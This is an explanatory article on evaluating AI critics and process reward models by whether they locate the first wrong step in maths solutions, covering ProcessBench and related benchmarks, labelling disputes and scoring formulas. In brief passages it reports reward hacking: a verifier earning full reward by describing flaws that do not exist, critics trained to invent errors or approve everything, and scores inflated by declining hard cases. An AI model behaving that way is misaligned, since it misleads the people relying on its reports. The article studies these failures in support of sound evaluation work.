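# Finding the first wrong step in mathematical solutions as a test for AI critics

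## The task and why it suits the testing of critics

A critic is a language model that reads a piece of work, such as a proof, a program or an exam answer, and reports its errors, usually with reasons. Developers want critics because language models now produce more work than people have time to check, and some of it is too difficult for most people to check. But a critic can object to sound work or approve faulty work, so testing one requires independent knowledge of where the errors are. Mathematical solutions suit such tests because they divide into steps, and an expert can mark the first wrong step.

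### Why a critic is hard to reward

Developers shape a model's behaviour largely by scoring its outputs and training it to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Suppose a critic gains *a* for reporting a real error, loses *b* for reporting a false one, and scores zero for staying silent. If a step has probability *p* of being wrong, objecting to it raises the critic's expected reward when *pa* > (1 − *p*)*b*, that is, when *p* > *b*/(*a* + *b*). If false reports carry no penalty, any chance of an error is enough to favour objecting, and training pushes the critic towards inventing errors. If the penalty is nine times the gain, objecting raises the expected reward only when the chance of a real error exceeds 90 per cent, and a critic that is rarely so certain will learn to approve nearly everything.

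The grader must also be able to tell a real error from an invented one, so choosing the two amounts is not enough. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier (a model that judges whether work is correct) on proofs that mathematicians had scored 0, 0.5 or 1. The reward depended on how close the verifier's score came to the mathematicians' score. On a flawed proof, the verifier could therefore receive the full reward by giving the right low score while describing a flaw that was not there. To fix this, they added a meta-verifier, a second model that checks whether the reported errors exist. They also describe the opposite fault, in which models that had learned only from final answers often declared proofs valid despite obvious logical flaws.

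Another approach is to reward the effect of criticism. *ReCrit* (2026) compares a model's solution before and after a round of criticism. The reward is 1.0 when a wrong solution becomes right and 0.6 when a right one stays right. The penalty is 1.0 when a right solution becomes wrong, but only 0.1 when a wrong one stays wrong, because the problem may be too hard for the model. A flat penalty for wrong final answers would treat these last two cases alike, although the criticism did harm only in the first.

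Tests of critics can be distorted in the same ways as rewards. A critic that objected to everything would appear to catch every error if the test contained only faulty solutions, and one that never objected would appear perfect if it contained only correct ones. A usable test therefore contains both, with the correct verdict known for each. It can then reveal both over-flagging and under-flagging. Over-flagging is reporting an error where there is none, either in a correct solution or in a correct step before the real error. Under-flagging is passing a solution or step that contains an error.

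### Why the test asks only for the first error

A step is a short passage of a solution, typically a paragraph, that makes one complete move in the reasoning. The first error is the earliest step at which the solution becomes unsound. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a collection of 3,400 solutions with expert labels. The steps of each solution are numbered from 0 to *n* − 1, and the critic must give the position of the first error, or −1 if no step is wrong. The benchmark's definition of error covers wrong calculations, invalid deductions and misapplied concepts, as well as missing conditions or justifications that affect whether the solution holds.

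Asking only for the first error avoids the question of how to grade later steps that depend on it, which has no settled answer. Suppose a step calculates *x* = 2 when the correct value is 3, and the next step doubles *x* and obtains 4. One expert could reasonably mark the doubling correct because it follows from the line above, and another could mark it wrong because 2*x* is 6.

Earlier projects had to choose a convention for labelling the steps after the first mistake. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) treated every step from the first major mistake onwards as incorrect, since their labels recorded whether the solution was correct so far. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, which produced the PRM800K set of step labels, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) gave no labels beyond the first incorrect step. They also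 observed that, without an answer that is easy to check, deciding whether a solution is correct amounts to finding its first mistake.

Because of this restriction, a critic can find a real error and still fail the test. This happens when a solution contains a second, independent error further down and the critic reports only that one. Detection and exact localization therefore need separate names. Detection means saying that a solution contains an error somewhere, and exact localization means naming the step labeled as the first error. Exact localization is much harder to achieve by luck, since a critic that knows an eight-step solution is faulty and picks a step at random will be right one time in eight.

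### A worked example

One problem in *ProcessBench* is to find the integer *n* between 0 and 180 for which cos *n*° = cos 568°. A small open model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, began its solution as follows.

| Step | Claim in the solution | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cosine repeats every 360°, so cos(θ + 360°*k*) = cos θ for any integer *k* | True |
| 1 | 568° − 360° = 208°, so cos 568° = cos 208° | True |
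| 2 | cos θ = cos(180° − θ), so cos 208° = cos(−28°) | False |
| 3 | cos(−θ) = cos θ, so cos(−28°) = cos 28° | True in itself, but it rests on step 2 |

The identity in step 2 has the wrong sign; the correct version is cos(180° − θ) = −cos θ. A calculator confirms the error, since cos 208° is about −0.883 and cos(−28°) is about +0.883. The error leads to *n* = 28. The solution needed the identity cos θ = cos(360° − θ), which turns 208° into the correct answer, 152°. The label is therefore 2, the third step, because the count starts from 0. Step 3 illustrates the difficulty with later steps, because its statement about cosine is true but it continues from the error in step 2.

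Only the answer 2 locates the error exactly here. A critic that answers −1 has under-flagged. A critic that answers 1 has detected that the solution is faulty but has over-flagged a sound subtraction. The answer 3 also counts as detection, although the critic has accepted the step that contains the error. Zheng and colleagues print the response of QwQ-32B-Preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering. It accepted steps 0 and 1, then questioned the identity in step 2 and tested it at 30°. Since cos 150° is the negative of cos 30°, it rejected the identity and answered 2.

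### Final answers, step scores and written reasons

Checking against an answer key would also have revealed that this solution is wrong, because 28 is not 152, but not where the reasoning failed. A matching answer doesn't prove that the reasoning is sound, either. If the solution had applied its false identity a second time, it would have turned cos 28° into cos 152° and reached the right answer through two errors that cancel. It would then be a flawed correct-answer solution, meaning one that reaches the right answer despite containing a wrong step.

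Solutions that reach the right answer but contain a wrong step are common enough to matter. Uesato and colleagues tested two models on grade-school word problems. A model trained to imitate human-written solutions gave a wrong answer on 22.3 per cent of problems, and a model trained only on whether its final answers were right gave one on 23.5 per cent. Among solutions with right answers, 11.4 per cent of the first model's contained a wrong step, against 19.8 per cent of the second's, but the annotators disagreed often enough that this difference is uncertain. The effect of difficulty is clearer. In the data of Zheng and colleagues, experts found a wrong step in 3.5 per cent of right-answer solutions to grade-school problems and in 51.8 per cent of those in the hardest set, drawn from Olympiad-level mathematics. A test that judged solutions only by their final answers would penalize a critic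 for objecting to any of these flawed solutions, even when the objection was correct.

The test can be used on process reward models (PRMs) as well as critics. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of reward models, distinguishes models that score a whole output from models that score its intermediate steps, and numerical scores from written critiques. A PRM scores each step of a solution for correctness, usually without written reasons. Researchers can convert these scores into a predicted first error by taking the earliest step that scores below a chosen threshold. A critic writes out its assessment and ends with a step number. Both are verifiers, and their predictions can be checked against the same label for the first wrong step.

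A critic's written reasons let a person examine an objection before acting on it, but the label shows only which step is the first wrong one, not whether the reasons are correct. A critic could receive full credit for naming step 2 of the cosine solution even if its reason was the false claim that 180 − 208 is not −28.

### Finding an error and repairing it

Uesato and colleagues and Lightman and colleagues used their labels mainly to train reward models that pick the best of many solutions. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, used the same kind of labels to investigate whether models fail to find their errors or fail to fix them. This was unclear from earlier attempts to have models correct their own reasoning, which had often turned right answers into wrong ones.

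The BIG-Bench Mistake dataset contains 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 model wrote for five kinds of task: sorting words, tracking shuffled objects, logical deduction, multistep arithmetic and closing sequences of brackets (Dyck languages). The tasks are deliberately artificial so that errors are unambiguous. Annotators without special expertise agreed almost perfectly on the first error in four of the tasks, and a program did most of the labelling for the bracket task. The five models tested did far worse, and the best of them, GPT-4, correctly located the first error or reported that there was none in 52.87 per cent of cases overall.

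The separate results for clean and faulty solutions show why a test needs both. On word sorting, when GPT-3.5-Turbo saw a whole solution at once, it passed every clean solution but located none of the errors in the faulty ones. More careful checking led to more false alarms. PaLM 2 passed 100 per cent of clean word-sorting solutions when it judged each as a whole, 74 per cent when it judged every step separately, and 35 per cent when it also reasoned in writing about every step. Its success on faulty solutions rose only from 0.4 to 11 per cent. Tyen and colleagues suggest that each additional check adds another chance of a false alarm. This is plausible, because if every check had an independent 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, a clean solution of 24 steps would pass only about 29 per cent of the time.

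For the repair experiment, the researchers gave PaLM 2 the true location of the first error. The model kept everything before that step, regenerated the step until it differed from the original, in up to eight attempts, and then completed the solution. This corrected between 18 and 44 per cent of the wrong answers, depending on the task, compared with 5 to 22 per cent when the location was random. It also spoiled up to 11 per cent of the right answers. These losses came from solutions that had reached the right answer despite an error, since the procedure left error-free solutions unchanged, and they matter more for a stronger model. The researchers calculated that, for shuffled objects, the procedure would raise an accuracy of 50 per cent to 68.6 but lower an accuracy of 99 per cent to 92.8. The experiment still supports their main conclusion that finding errors was the bottleneck.

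Later work has qualified the claim that models cannot find errors, at least in their own work. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports a "blind spot", averaging 64.5 per cent across models, for errors that a model corrects in outside text but not in its own output. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) showed models the same wrong claim either inside their own reasoning or as a message from elsewhere, such as a user or a stored memory. Presenting it as an outside message raised the rate of explicit correction by 23 to 93 percentage points, with significant gains in 10 of 12 settings. Each setting had only 30 cases. The models also often reached the right answer without mentioning the wrong claim, so the change was partly in their readiness to flag it. These findings are a reason to give a critic somebody else's work to read, but they do not explain GPT-4's score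 on BIG-Bench Mistake, because GPT-4 was already reading solutions by PaLM 2.

Newer models have beaten that score. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) repeated the test with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The table compares their results for OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model that is no longer current, with Tyen and colleagues' results for GPT-4.

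| Task (percentage correct) | GPT-4, whole solution at once | GPT-4, best of three prompting methods | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing brackets | 17.1 | 44.3 | 88.7 |
| Logical deduction | 40.7 | 67.7 | 82.7 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 44.0 | 44.0 | 91.0 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 62.3 | 90.7 | 92.0 |
| Word sorting | 35.0 | 44.3 | 64.3 |

von Recum and colleagues compare o3 with the first GPT-4 column, which makes the progress look more uniform than it was. On shuffled objects, GPT-4 had already come close to o3's score when it reasoned in writing about each step. On arithmetic and brackets the improvement is large by either comparison, and o3 achieved it without the worked examples that GPT-4 received. The bracket task also found a place in a harder benchmark, where Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025), in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, recorded 8 per cent for GPT-4o, a general-purpose model,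 and 56 per cent for the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Word sorting remained o3's weakest task, with more than a third of its answers wrong on solutions that people without special training can check reliably.

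## How the first wrong step is labelled

Competition mathematics is much harder to label than the artificial tasks in BIG-Bench Mistake. Even doctoral students in mathematics hesitate when labelling it, and two experts who agree that a solution is wrong may disagree about which step contains the first error. The labels therefore depend on who makes them, how many people must agree, and how "error" is defined in the instructions.

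### Building *ProcessBench*

Zheng and colleagues took problems from the test sets of four public collections. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems and MATH contains high-school competition problems, while OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH reach Olympiad level. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions, to give the set a variety of styles. For the two hardest collections, the team left out four of the less accurate models.

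The solutions then had to be divided into comparable steps. Models usually separate paragraphs with blank lines, but some start a new paragraph after every line of algebra and others put several steps in one paragraph. The team removed all the line breaks and had a language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, insert new ones so that each paragraph held one complete step. The model also changed the text in fewer than 0.5 per cent of cases, and the team removed any solution whose final answer had changed. Where the breaks fall affects the difficulty of the test, because a critic has fewer possible locations for the error when a solution is divided into three long paragraphs than when the same text is divided into twelve.

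The same model compared the final answers with the answer key. The final set has equal numbers of right and wrong answers, 200 of each for GSM8K and 500 of each for the other collections. The annotators had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics and had passed an exam. They still became slow and hesitant when they were unsure how to solve a problem, so the team gave them reference solutions but told them to check every step of the model's solution.

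Three experts labelled each solution. If they disagreed, a fourth and if necessary a fifth joined them, until three had given the same label. The team discarded a solution if no label had three votes after five experts. It also discarded solutions in which the experts found no error although the final answer did not match the key, which happened in under 1 per cent of cases. Overall, the team discarded about 30 per cent of the solutions. Of the 3,400 that remained, 2,221 contain an error and 1,179 do not.

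| Collection | First three experts agreed, faulty solutions | First three experts agreed, clean solutions | Right-answer solutions with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.7% | 95.9% | 7 of 200 (3.5%) |
| MATH | 59.4% | 91.9% | 94 of 500 (18.8%) |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 85.0% | 161 of 500 (32.2%) |
| Omni-MATH | 47.8% | 80.1% | 259 of 500 (51.8%) |

### What the voting rule keeps and discards

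Experts agreed sooner on solutions without errors, partly because anyone who finds no error can only answer −1, while those who find one can disagree about which step it is in. The percentages in the table cover only the solutions the team kept. When the discarded 30 per cent are included, the first three experts gave the same label to roughly 46 per cent of all the solutions they read.

A solution drops out for lack of agreement only when its five votes are spread over at least three labels, because five votes split between two labels always give one of them a majority. Solutions whose votes are split between two steps therefore stay in the set. Suppose 60 per cent of qualified experts would mark step 4 of a solution as the first error and 40 per cent would mark step 5. Step 4 would reach three votes first about 68 per cent of the time, and step 5 the other 32 per cent. A critic that named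 the losing step would score nothing for that solution, although many experts would have agreed with it.

The discards probably make the test easier than a random sample of solutions would be. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the discarded solutions may include particularly hard problems, some of them too hard for the annotators. Annotators were also slower to agree on faulty solutions, which suggests that the discards removed more faulty solutions than error-free ones, especially those whose first error is debatable. A looser agreement rule would keep more of these cases but make the labels less certain. *LSR-Ben* (2026), a similar benchmark for logic and science, requires only two of three annotators to agree, and its discard rate was about 15 per cent.

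Nobody appears to have published an independent audit of the *ProcessBench* labels, so their error rate is unknown. Zheng and colleagues warn that some may be wrong, particularly on Olympiad-level problems. Audits of physics benchmarks are another reason for caution. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, and judged 16 of the reference answers to be incorrect or physically defective. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), auditors examined 152 cases from three public physics benchmarks and attributed 148 to faults in the benchmark or its grading and four to the models. Both audits concern final answers in physics, so they give no error rate for step labels in mathematics. But the *ProcessBench* experts had reference solutions when they labelled the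 steps, and a mistake in a reference could have carried over into a label.

Even when the reference is correct, an expert who knows that a solution ends at the right answer may read its middle steps less critically. Yeadon and colleagues list this as a possible weakness of their own labels. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that annotators first examine the reasoning with the solution's final answer hidden, then judge whether the answer follows from it.

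### Right answers with wrong steps

The last column of the table shows why final answers make poor labels for steps. Treating all 1,700 solutions with right answers as clean would have mislabelled 521 of them. Nearly a quarter of all faulty solutions would have passed as sound, including about a third of the faulty solutions from Omni-MATH. The proportion mislabelled rose with problem difficulty for every model that wrote solutions, and no single model was notably worse than the rest. Rollout labels, which grade a step by how often continuations from it reach the right answer, have the same weakness.

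*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines how wrong reasoning can lead to right answers. Four annotators reviewed the output of a small model trained only on whether its final answers were right, and sorted the faults into six types. The most common, with 34 of 131 cases, was ignoring a condition that an operation requires, such as dividing by *x* without checking that *x* is not zero. Some errors did not affect the quantity requested, as when a solution finds *x* = −5 instead of 5 but the question asks only for |*x*|. Others led to the right answer by coincidence, as in cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4. The model also generalized from a few tested cases, or assumed a special case that happened to be the right one.

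The remaining type, the "miracle step", is a sudden jump to the correct result from reasoning that does not lead there. Mang and colleagues had the model answer without working through the problems, then checked whether the right answer was among its 64 most likely responses. It was for 83 per cent of the problems with miracle steps and 63 per cent of the problems with other faults. They think this suggests that the model had partly memorized the answers, though the comparison does not rule out other shortcuts. Stronger models also made such errors, but they were tested on 32 questions chosen because every right answer from the small model had come from bad reasoning. Their error rates, from 4 of 29 right answers for GPT-5 to 12 of 25 for o4-mini, therefore do not reflect ordinary use.

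A wrong step in a solution that reaches the right answer is not always serious. Yeadon and colleagues collected 237 physics solutions from three frontier models of early 2026. Of the 154 that reached the right answer, 24 contained a false step. In eight cases the model had repaired the error or made it in a line of thought that it later dropped, in seven the false claim was a side remark, and in another seven the result did not depend on the miscalculation. The error undermined the argument for the answer in only two cases. One of these concerned a violin with a mute on its bridge. The model had to say whether a resonance frequency goes up or down, and it answered "down" because the amplitude falls. The answer was correct, but a fall in amplitude does not imply a fall in frequency.

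The measured rate of flawed solutions with correct answers therefore depends heavily on whether harmless errors count. In the physics data it is 15.6 per cent if every false step counts and 1.3 per cent if only the two serious failures do. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) took a middle position and let annotators disregard minor errors that do not affect the final answer. *ProcessBench* counts such errors and does not record how much each one mattered. Its figure of 51.8 per cent for Omni-MATH is the share of correct-answer solutions that contained a wrong step, which may be higher than the share that reached the answer by luck. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) found that most wrong steps written by reasoning models are not used to derive the final answer.

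### Natural and injected errors

*ProcessBench* contains natural errors, made by models trying to solve the problems, but those models date from 2024 or earlier. Newer models may make subtler ones. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) took 80 problems from mathematical competitions held in 2024 or later and had three leading models of 2025, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, write a step-by-step solution to each. The researchers removed unsuitable responses, which left 200 solutions with 1,860 steps. Most of the annotators had an advanced education in mathematics, and their initial labels went through three rounds of review. The work took more than 500 hours, or at least two and a half hours per solution.

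In *Hard2Verify*, 78.5 per cent of the solutions answer open-ended questions, such as requests for a proof, compared with 10.3 per cent in *ProcessBench* by the *Hard2Verify* team's count. Remembering the answer to a problem gives a critic little help in checking a proof.

The set also has labels for the steps after the first error. A step derived from an earlier mistake counts as wrong, even if it contains no new one, whereas many examiners would give credit for correct work on a wrong intermediate result. The 780 steps labelled "incorrect" therefore include some that only inherit an earlier mistake. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right but produced only four fully correct solutions out of 72. The rule makes no difference to a critic that has to name only the first error. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), which covers reasoning about sound recordings, has a similar rule. It gives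 the later step the same error type as the mistake it relies on, so its labels do not separate inherited errors from new ones either.

Injecting errors into correct solutions is a cheaper method. For *PRMBench*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite correct solutions from PRM800K to contain faults of chosen types, such as a contradiction between steps, a missing condition or a theorem from the wrong domain. The resulting set has 6,216 test cases, including a small group of alternative correct solutions. Five volunteers checked a tenth of the cases and judged more than 92 per cent of the modifications correct and reasonable. If that sample is representative, up to about 500 cases in the full set may be defective.

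When researchers inject a fault, they know its location and type, which are hard to determine for natural errors. They can also include rare types as often as common ones. *PRMBench* can therefore show which types of fault a critic misses. Human annotators struggle to classify natural errors by type. Zheng and colleagues did not ask them to because they considered the classification intractable, and Yeadon and colleagues dropped the question after a trial in which two categories accounted for about three quarters of the answers.

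Injected errors are less suited to showing how many errors a critic would miss in practice. Pandit and colleagues object that they may not resemble the errors models make on their own. A natural error often follows from a misunderstanding that shapes the whole solution, but an injected one interrupts sound reasoning, and a critic might notice the interruption without understanding the mathematics. *PRMBench* also treats redundant steps as faults, although Song and colleagues say that redundancy does not affect correctness. Under the definition in *ProcessBench*, a critic that accepts a true but unnecessary step has not missed an error.

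### How far experts agree

*ProcessBench* reports agreement only for the solutions it kept. The physics study's pilot provides less filtered figures. Six annotators independently labelled 18 solutions after studying worked examples and a training video. Pairwise agreement was 0.930 on whether the final answer was correct and 0.859 on whether the solution contained an error. Agreement on the exact step of the first error was only 0.434, rising to 0.643 when a difference of one step counted as agreement. Some of that rise is due to chance, because the looser criterion is easier to meet, but it also suggests that many disagreements were between neighbouring steps.

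The main study got a similar result by a different method. Physicists labelled 174 of the 237 solutions. Separately, two language models labelled all 237, with one model challenging the other's findings. For the solutions labelled by both groups, the two sets of labels agreed on whether there was an error in 79.3 per cent of cases. Where both named a step, it was the same one in 51.4 per cent of cases, compared with 15.1 per cent for random choice. The lead author settled the disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label. He decided the labels for 16 of the 24 solutions that reached the correct answer despite an error, so results for that group depend heavily on his judgement.

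The difficulty also arises outside physics. For *How2Everything* (2026), annotators looked for critical failures in how-to instructions. Their agreement fell to 0.307 when they had to give the same location for the first failure (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). Critics that name a different step from the label may therefore sometimes be as right as the annotators, and exact localization deserves less confidence than detection.

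### Disputes over what counts as the first error

Exploratory reasoning caused the most disagreement in the physics pilot. Models often try an approach, find that it fails and move on. Under the rules that Yeadon and colleagues adopted, a false statement made during such an attempt is an error, even if the model corrects it later, but the failed attempt itself is not. In one solution, the model wrote that the Choi rank was one, calculated several steps later that it was *d*, and continued with the correct value. The label marks the original statement. Under this rule, annotators need not judge how much an error influenced the conclusion, which Yeadon and colleagues consider a less reliable judgement. However, a solution can count as faulty even though its final argument is sound.

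Self-correction also complicates the labelling of later steps. *Beyond the First Error*, by Yang, He and colleagues, criticizes training labels that treat every step after the first mistake as wrong, because in long reasoning a model may notice the mistake and return to a correct path.

Annotators also need a rule for steps that may be true but are not justified. The projects differ in how they label both these steps and false steps that do no harm.

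| Labelling rules | Step without sufficient justification | False step that does not affect the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Error if the gap affects the solution's validity | Error |
| Pandit and colleagues | Error | Error |
| Wang and colleagues | Error if essential reasoning is missing | Annotators may ignore it if minor |
| Yeadon and colleagues | Not an error unless it asserts something false | Error |

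The strict treatment of gaps suits proofs, whose purpose is to justify a result. It suits physics calculations less well, because physicists routinely omit derivations that their readers can supply. A critic that has learned one convention will appear to flag too many or too few steps on a set that follows another, even if it understands the solutions perfectly.

The hardest disputes concern errors that become visible only after the step that caused them. Suppose a solution must count the ways to seat four people round a table, where rotations count as the same arrangement. One step states that four people can stand in a row in 4! = 24 ways, and the next wrongly concludes that there are 24 seatings, when there are 6. The first step is true, so an annotator looking for the earliest false claim would mark the second. Another might mark the first, because the wrong method begins there.

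Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, argue that a checker should look for the origin of an error and not just the place where it shows. A checker that reads forwards checks whether the problem and the earlier steps support each new step, and stops at the first unsupported step. The proposed method, PRO, also checks whether each step is a valid basis for the next. If a step passes the forward test but fails this one, PRO divides it and the next step into smaller steps and checks them again. It then compares possible origins of the error, partly by testing the effect of rewriting them.

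The paper proves that adding the second test never delays the first warning and sometimes makes it earlier. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since the extended checker stops wherever the forward checker would and at some earlier places too. An earlier warning does not necessarily mark the correct location, because when two steps don't match, either one may be wrong. The paper acknowledges this, so PRO has a separate stage for finding the origin of the error.

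The first error may also be in a different step from the one most responsible for the wrong answer. Yeadon and colleagues gave their annotators an example in which a height of *R* is misread as 2*R* in step 2 and the solution then uses 2*R* consistently. A separate mistake in step 7 determines the numerical answer, but the correct label is still step 2.

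## How critics are scored

Researchers score a critic by comparing its answers with the fixed labels and counting matches and mismatches. They combine these counts using different formulas, and the choice of formula can change which of two critics ranks higher.

### Error accuracy, clean accuracy and balanced F1

Zheng and colleagues score a critic separately on the faulty and clean solutions in *ProcessBench*. Error accuracy (*a*) is the share of faulty solutions whose first wrong step the critic identifies exactly. Clean accuracy (*b*) is the share of correct solutions that the critic marks as correct. Their F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*). Pandit and colleagues call the same quantity balanced F1 and report it beside balanced accuracy, the ordinary average, (*a* + *b*)/2. The table compares the two measures for four invented critics on eight-step solutions.

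| Invented critic | Error accuracy | Clean accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Flags everything, at a random step | 0.125 | 0 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Lenient | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| Even-handed | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

The formula for balanced F1 multiplies the two accuracies, so the score is zero if either accuracy is zero. The score can never exceed twice the smaller accuracy. The lenient critic could pass every clean solution and still score only 0.33, even though it has the same balanced accuracy as the even-handed critic.

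Real models come close to both extremes. In *FinVerBench* (2026), a test built on financial statements with planted errors, seven of fourteen complete model runs flagged every statement, so they caught all the errors but passed no clean statement. At the other end, Pandit and colleagues report a balanced accuracy of 49.4 per cent and a balanced F1 of 2.5 per cent for Llama-3.3-70B, so one accuracy must have been about 98 per cent and the other about 1 per cent.

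A critic that passes everything has a balanced accuracy of 0.5. *VerifierBench* (2026), which tests programs that models write to check the work of AI agents, rescales the measure to *a* + *b* − 1, where *a* is the share of faulty work rejected and *b* is the share of correct work accepted. The checker doesn't have to locate the wrong step. On this scale, a checker that always gives the same verdict scores 0 and a perfect checker scores 1.

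A scoring rule must also deal with critics that give no usable answer. *VerifierBench* counts a crash or a malformed output as a failure. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026), which tests tools that look for made-up references, leaves out the entries on which a language model answers "uncertain", but reports the share it decided. Without that share, a critic could raise its score unnoticed by declining the hard cases.

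### The same words with opposite meanings

The ordinary F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of a critic's flags that are right, and recall is the share of errors that it flags. Balanced F1 replaces precision with clean accuracy, so the two scores are not comparable even when a paper calls both F1.

Papers also differ in which class they call "positive". Pandit and colleagues use it for correct work, so their true positive rate measures how often a critic accepts correct steps or solutions. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, use the same *Hard2Verify* solutions but treat "contains error" as positive, so their true positives are errors found. A "false positive" is therefore a missed error under the first convention and correct work marked as wrong under the second. The names error accuracy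 and clean accuracy avoid the ambiguity.

Ordinary F1 depends on which class is treated as positive. In the data from *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (2025), about 87 per cent of answers are correct. A model that approved every answer would have an F1 of 0.93 if correct answers were the positive class, and 0 if incorrect answers were. The paper therefore focuses on F1 for incorrect sentences.

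In *PRMBench*, Song and colleagues use a weighted sum of the two F1 scores, which penalises lenient models less than balanced F1 does. One PRM in their comparison correctly classified 95 per cent of correct steps and 13 per cent of wrong ones. It scored 54.2, above the 50.0 for random guessing. The harmonic mean of its two accuracies would be about 23.

### Four outcomes on a faulty solution

When a solution contains an error, a critic can flag a step before the first error (early), the step with the first error (exact), or a later step (late), or it can accept the solution as correct (missed). Yeadon and colleagues count these four outcomes separately. Error accuracy counts only exact flags as correct and does not distinguish between the other three outcomes. The table gives the counts for two more invented critics, each reading 100 faulty solutions.

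| Outcome | Critic A | Critic B |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 5 | 35 |
| Exact | 50 | 50 |
| Late | 10 | 10 |
| Missed | 35 | 5 |

Both critics have an error accuracy of 0.50, and if they also pass the same share of clean solutions, they have the same balanced F1. But critic A passes a third of the faulty solutions as clean, while critic B flags a sound step in a third of them. An author who trusted critic B would often rewrite a correct passage and leave the error in place. Clean accuracy partly reveals this problem, since a critic that flags a clean solution is also rejecting a sound step. It may understate the problem, however, if the clean solutions in a test are shorter or answer easier problems than the faulty ones.

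A late flag, which names a step after the first wrong one, is harder to judge. The critic has correctly marked the solution as wrong, but that step may be a consequence of the first mistake or a second mistake. A late flag is far better than a miss for someone deciding whether to rely on the solution, but it is less useful to someone repairing it, who has to work backwards to find the first mistake.

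The four-way count also explains why error accuracy can fall as a critic becomes stricter. As the threshold for the PRM in *FreePRM* (2025) rose, clean accuracy fell gradually, while error accuracy first rose and then dropped sharply. A higher threshold can only add flags, so the PRM cannot have missed more faulty solutions. Error accuracy must have dropped because the PRM's first flag more often came before the real error.

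Yeadon and colleagues used the count to examine what happens when a critic receives the correct final answer. Having the answer helped critics detect that a physics solution was faulty more than it helped them locate the error. The share of faulty solutions that critics missed fell from 38.3 to 16.5 per cent, but exact localization rose by only 12 percentage points, and late flags rose from 20.9 to 34.7 per cent.

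Some researchers also measure how far a misplaced flag is from the label. *TrajAudit* (2026), a tool that looks for the decisive mistake in the records of coding agents, placed 81 per cent of its misplaced flags too late, with an average delay of 14.5 steps. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, divide the distance by the length of the solution, so a two-step miss counts for more in a short solution. In their data, models flagged misunderstandings of the question much too late but showed no such tendency with calculation mistakes. This may be because a misread question can take several steps to produce a visibly odd result.

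A critic can name the right step for the wrong reason, so *MR-GSM8K* (2023), an earlier benchmark of grade-school problems, also checks the critic's explanation whenever it names the right step. The overall score is a weighted sum of three parts: the correlation between the critic's verdicts and the true ones, the share of faulty solutions in which the critic names the right step, and the share in which it also gives the right reason. Llama3-8B named the right step in 29.1 per cent of faulty solutions, but named both the right step and the right reason in only 15.0 per cent. For GPT-4-Turbo the figures were 48.8 and 46.3 per cent, so it nearly always gave the right reason when it named the right step.

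### Correcting for lucky guesses

A random guess is more likely to find the first error in a short solution than in a long one. Srivatsa and colleagues found that random guessing was right 18.32 per cent of the time on a set of faulty solutions averaging about six steps, and 9.52 per cent of the time on a set averaging about thirteen. An accuracy of 40 per cent is therefore more impressive on the longer solutions.

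Yeadon and colleagues correct for lucky guesses with the formula (*L* − *L*<sub>chance</sub>)/(1 − *L*<sub>chance</sub>). *L* is error accuracy, and *L*<sub>chance</sub> is the error accuracy the critic would have if it flagged the same solutions but chose the step at random. The result is 0 for a critic that does no better than chance and 1 for one that is always right.

Suppose a critic reads 100 faulty solutions of eight steps each, flags 80 of them as faulty, and correctly identifies the first wrong step in 45. If it had picked a step at random in each flagged solution, it would have been right in 80/8 = 10 cases on average, so its corrected score is (0.45 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10), or about 0.39. A critic that flagged all 100 solutions and also found 45 errors would have a corrected score of about 0.37, because random picks would have been right in 12.5 cases on average.

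The correction is most useful when researchers relax the test to accept a flag within one step of the label, which seems fair because experts often disagree about neighbouring steps. In the physics study, this change raised the average success rate of critics working without the reference answer by 11.1 percentage points, but it raised the chance rate by 13.6. The corrected scores were almost identical, at 0.199 for exact flags and 0.201 for flags within one step, so the higher success rate was not evidence that the critics had been nearly right.

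Random placement is a lenient baseline because it treats every step as equally likely to contain the first error. Errors in *ProcessBench* cluster near the start of solutions, often in steps 0 to 3 for the two easier collections. A critic could beat random placement there by always naming an early step, without reading the mathematics. Yeadon and colleagues acknowledge that a baseline that shared the critics' preference for early steps would be stricter.

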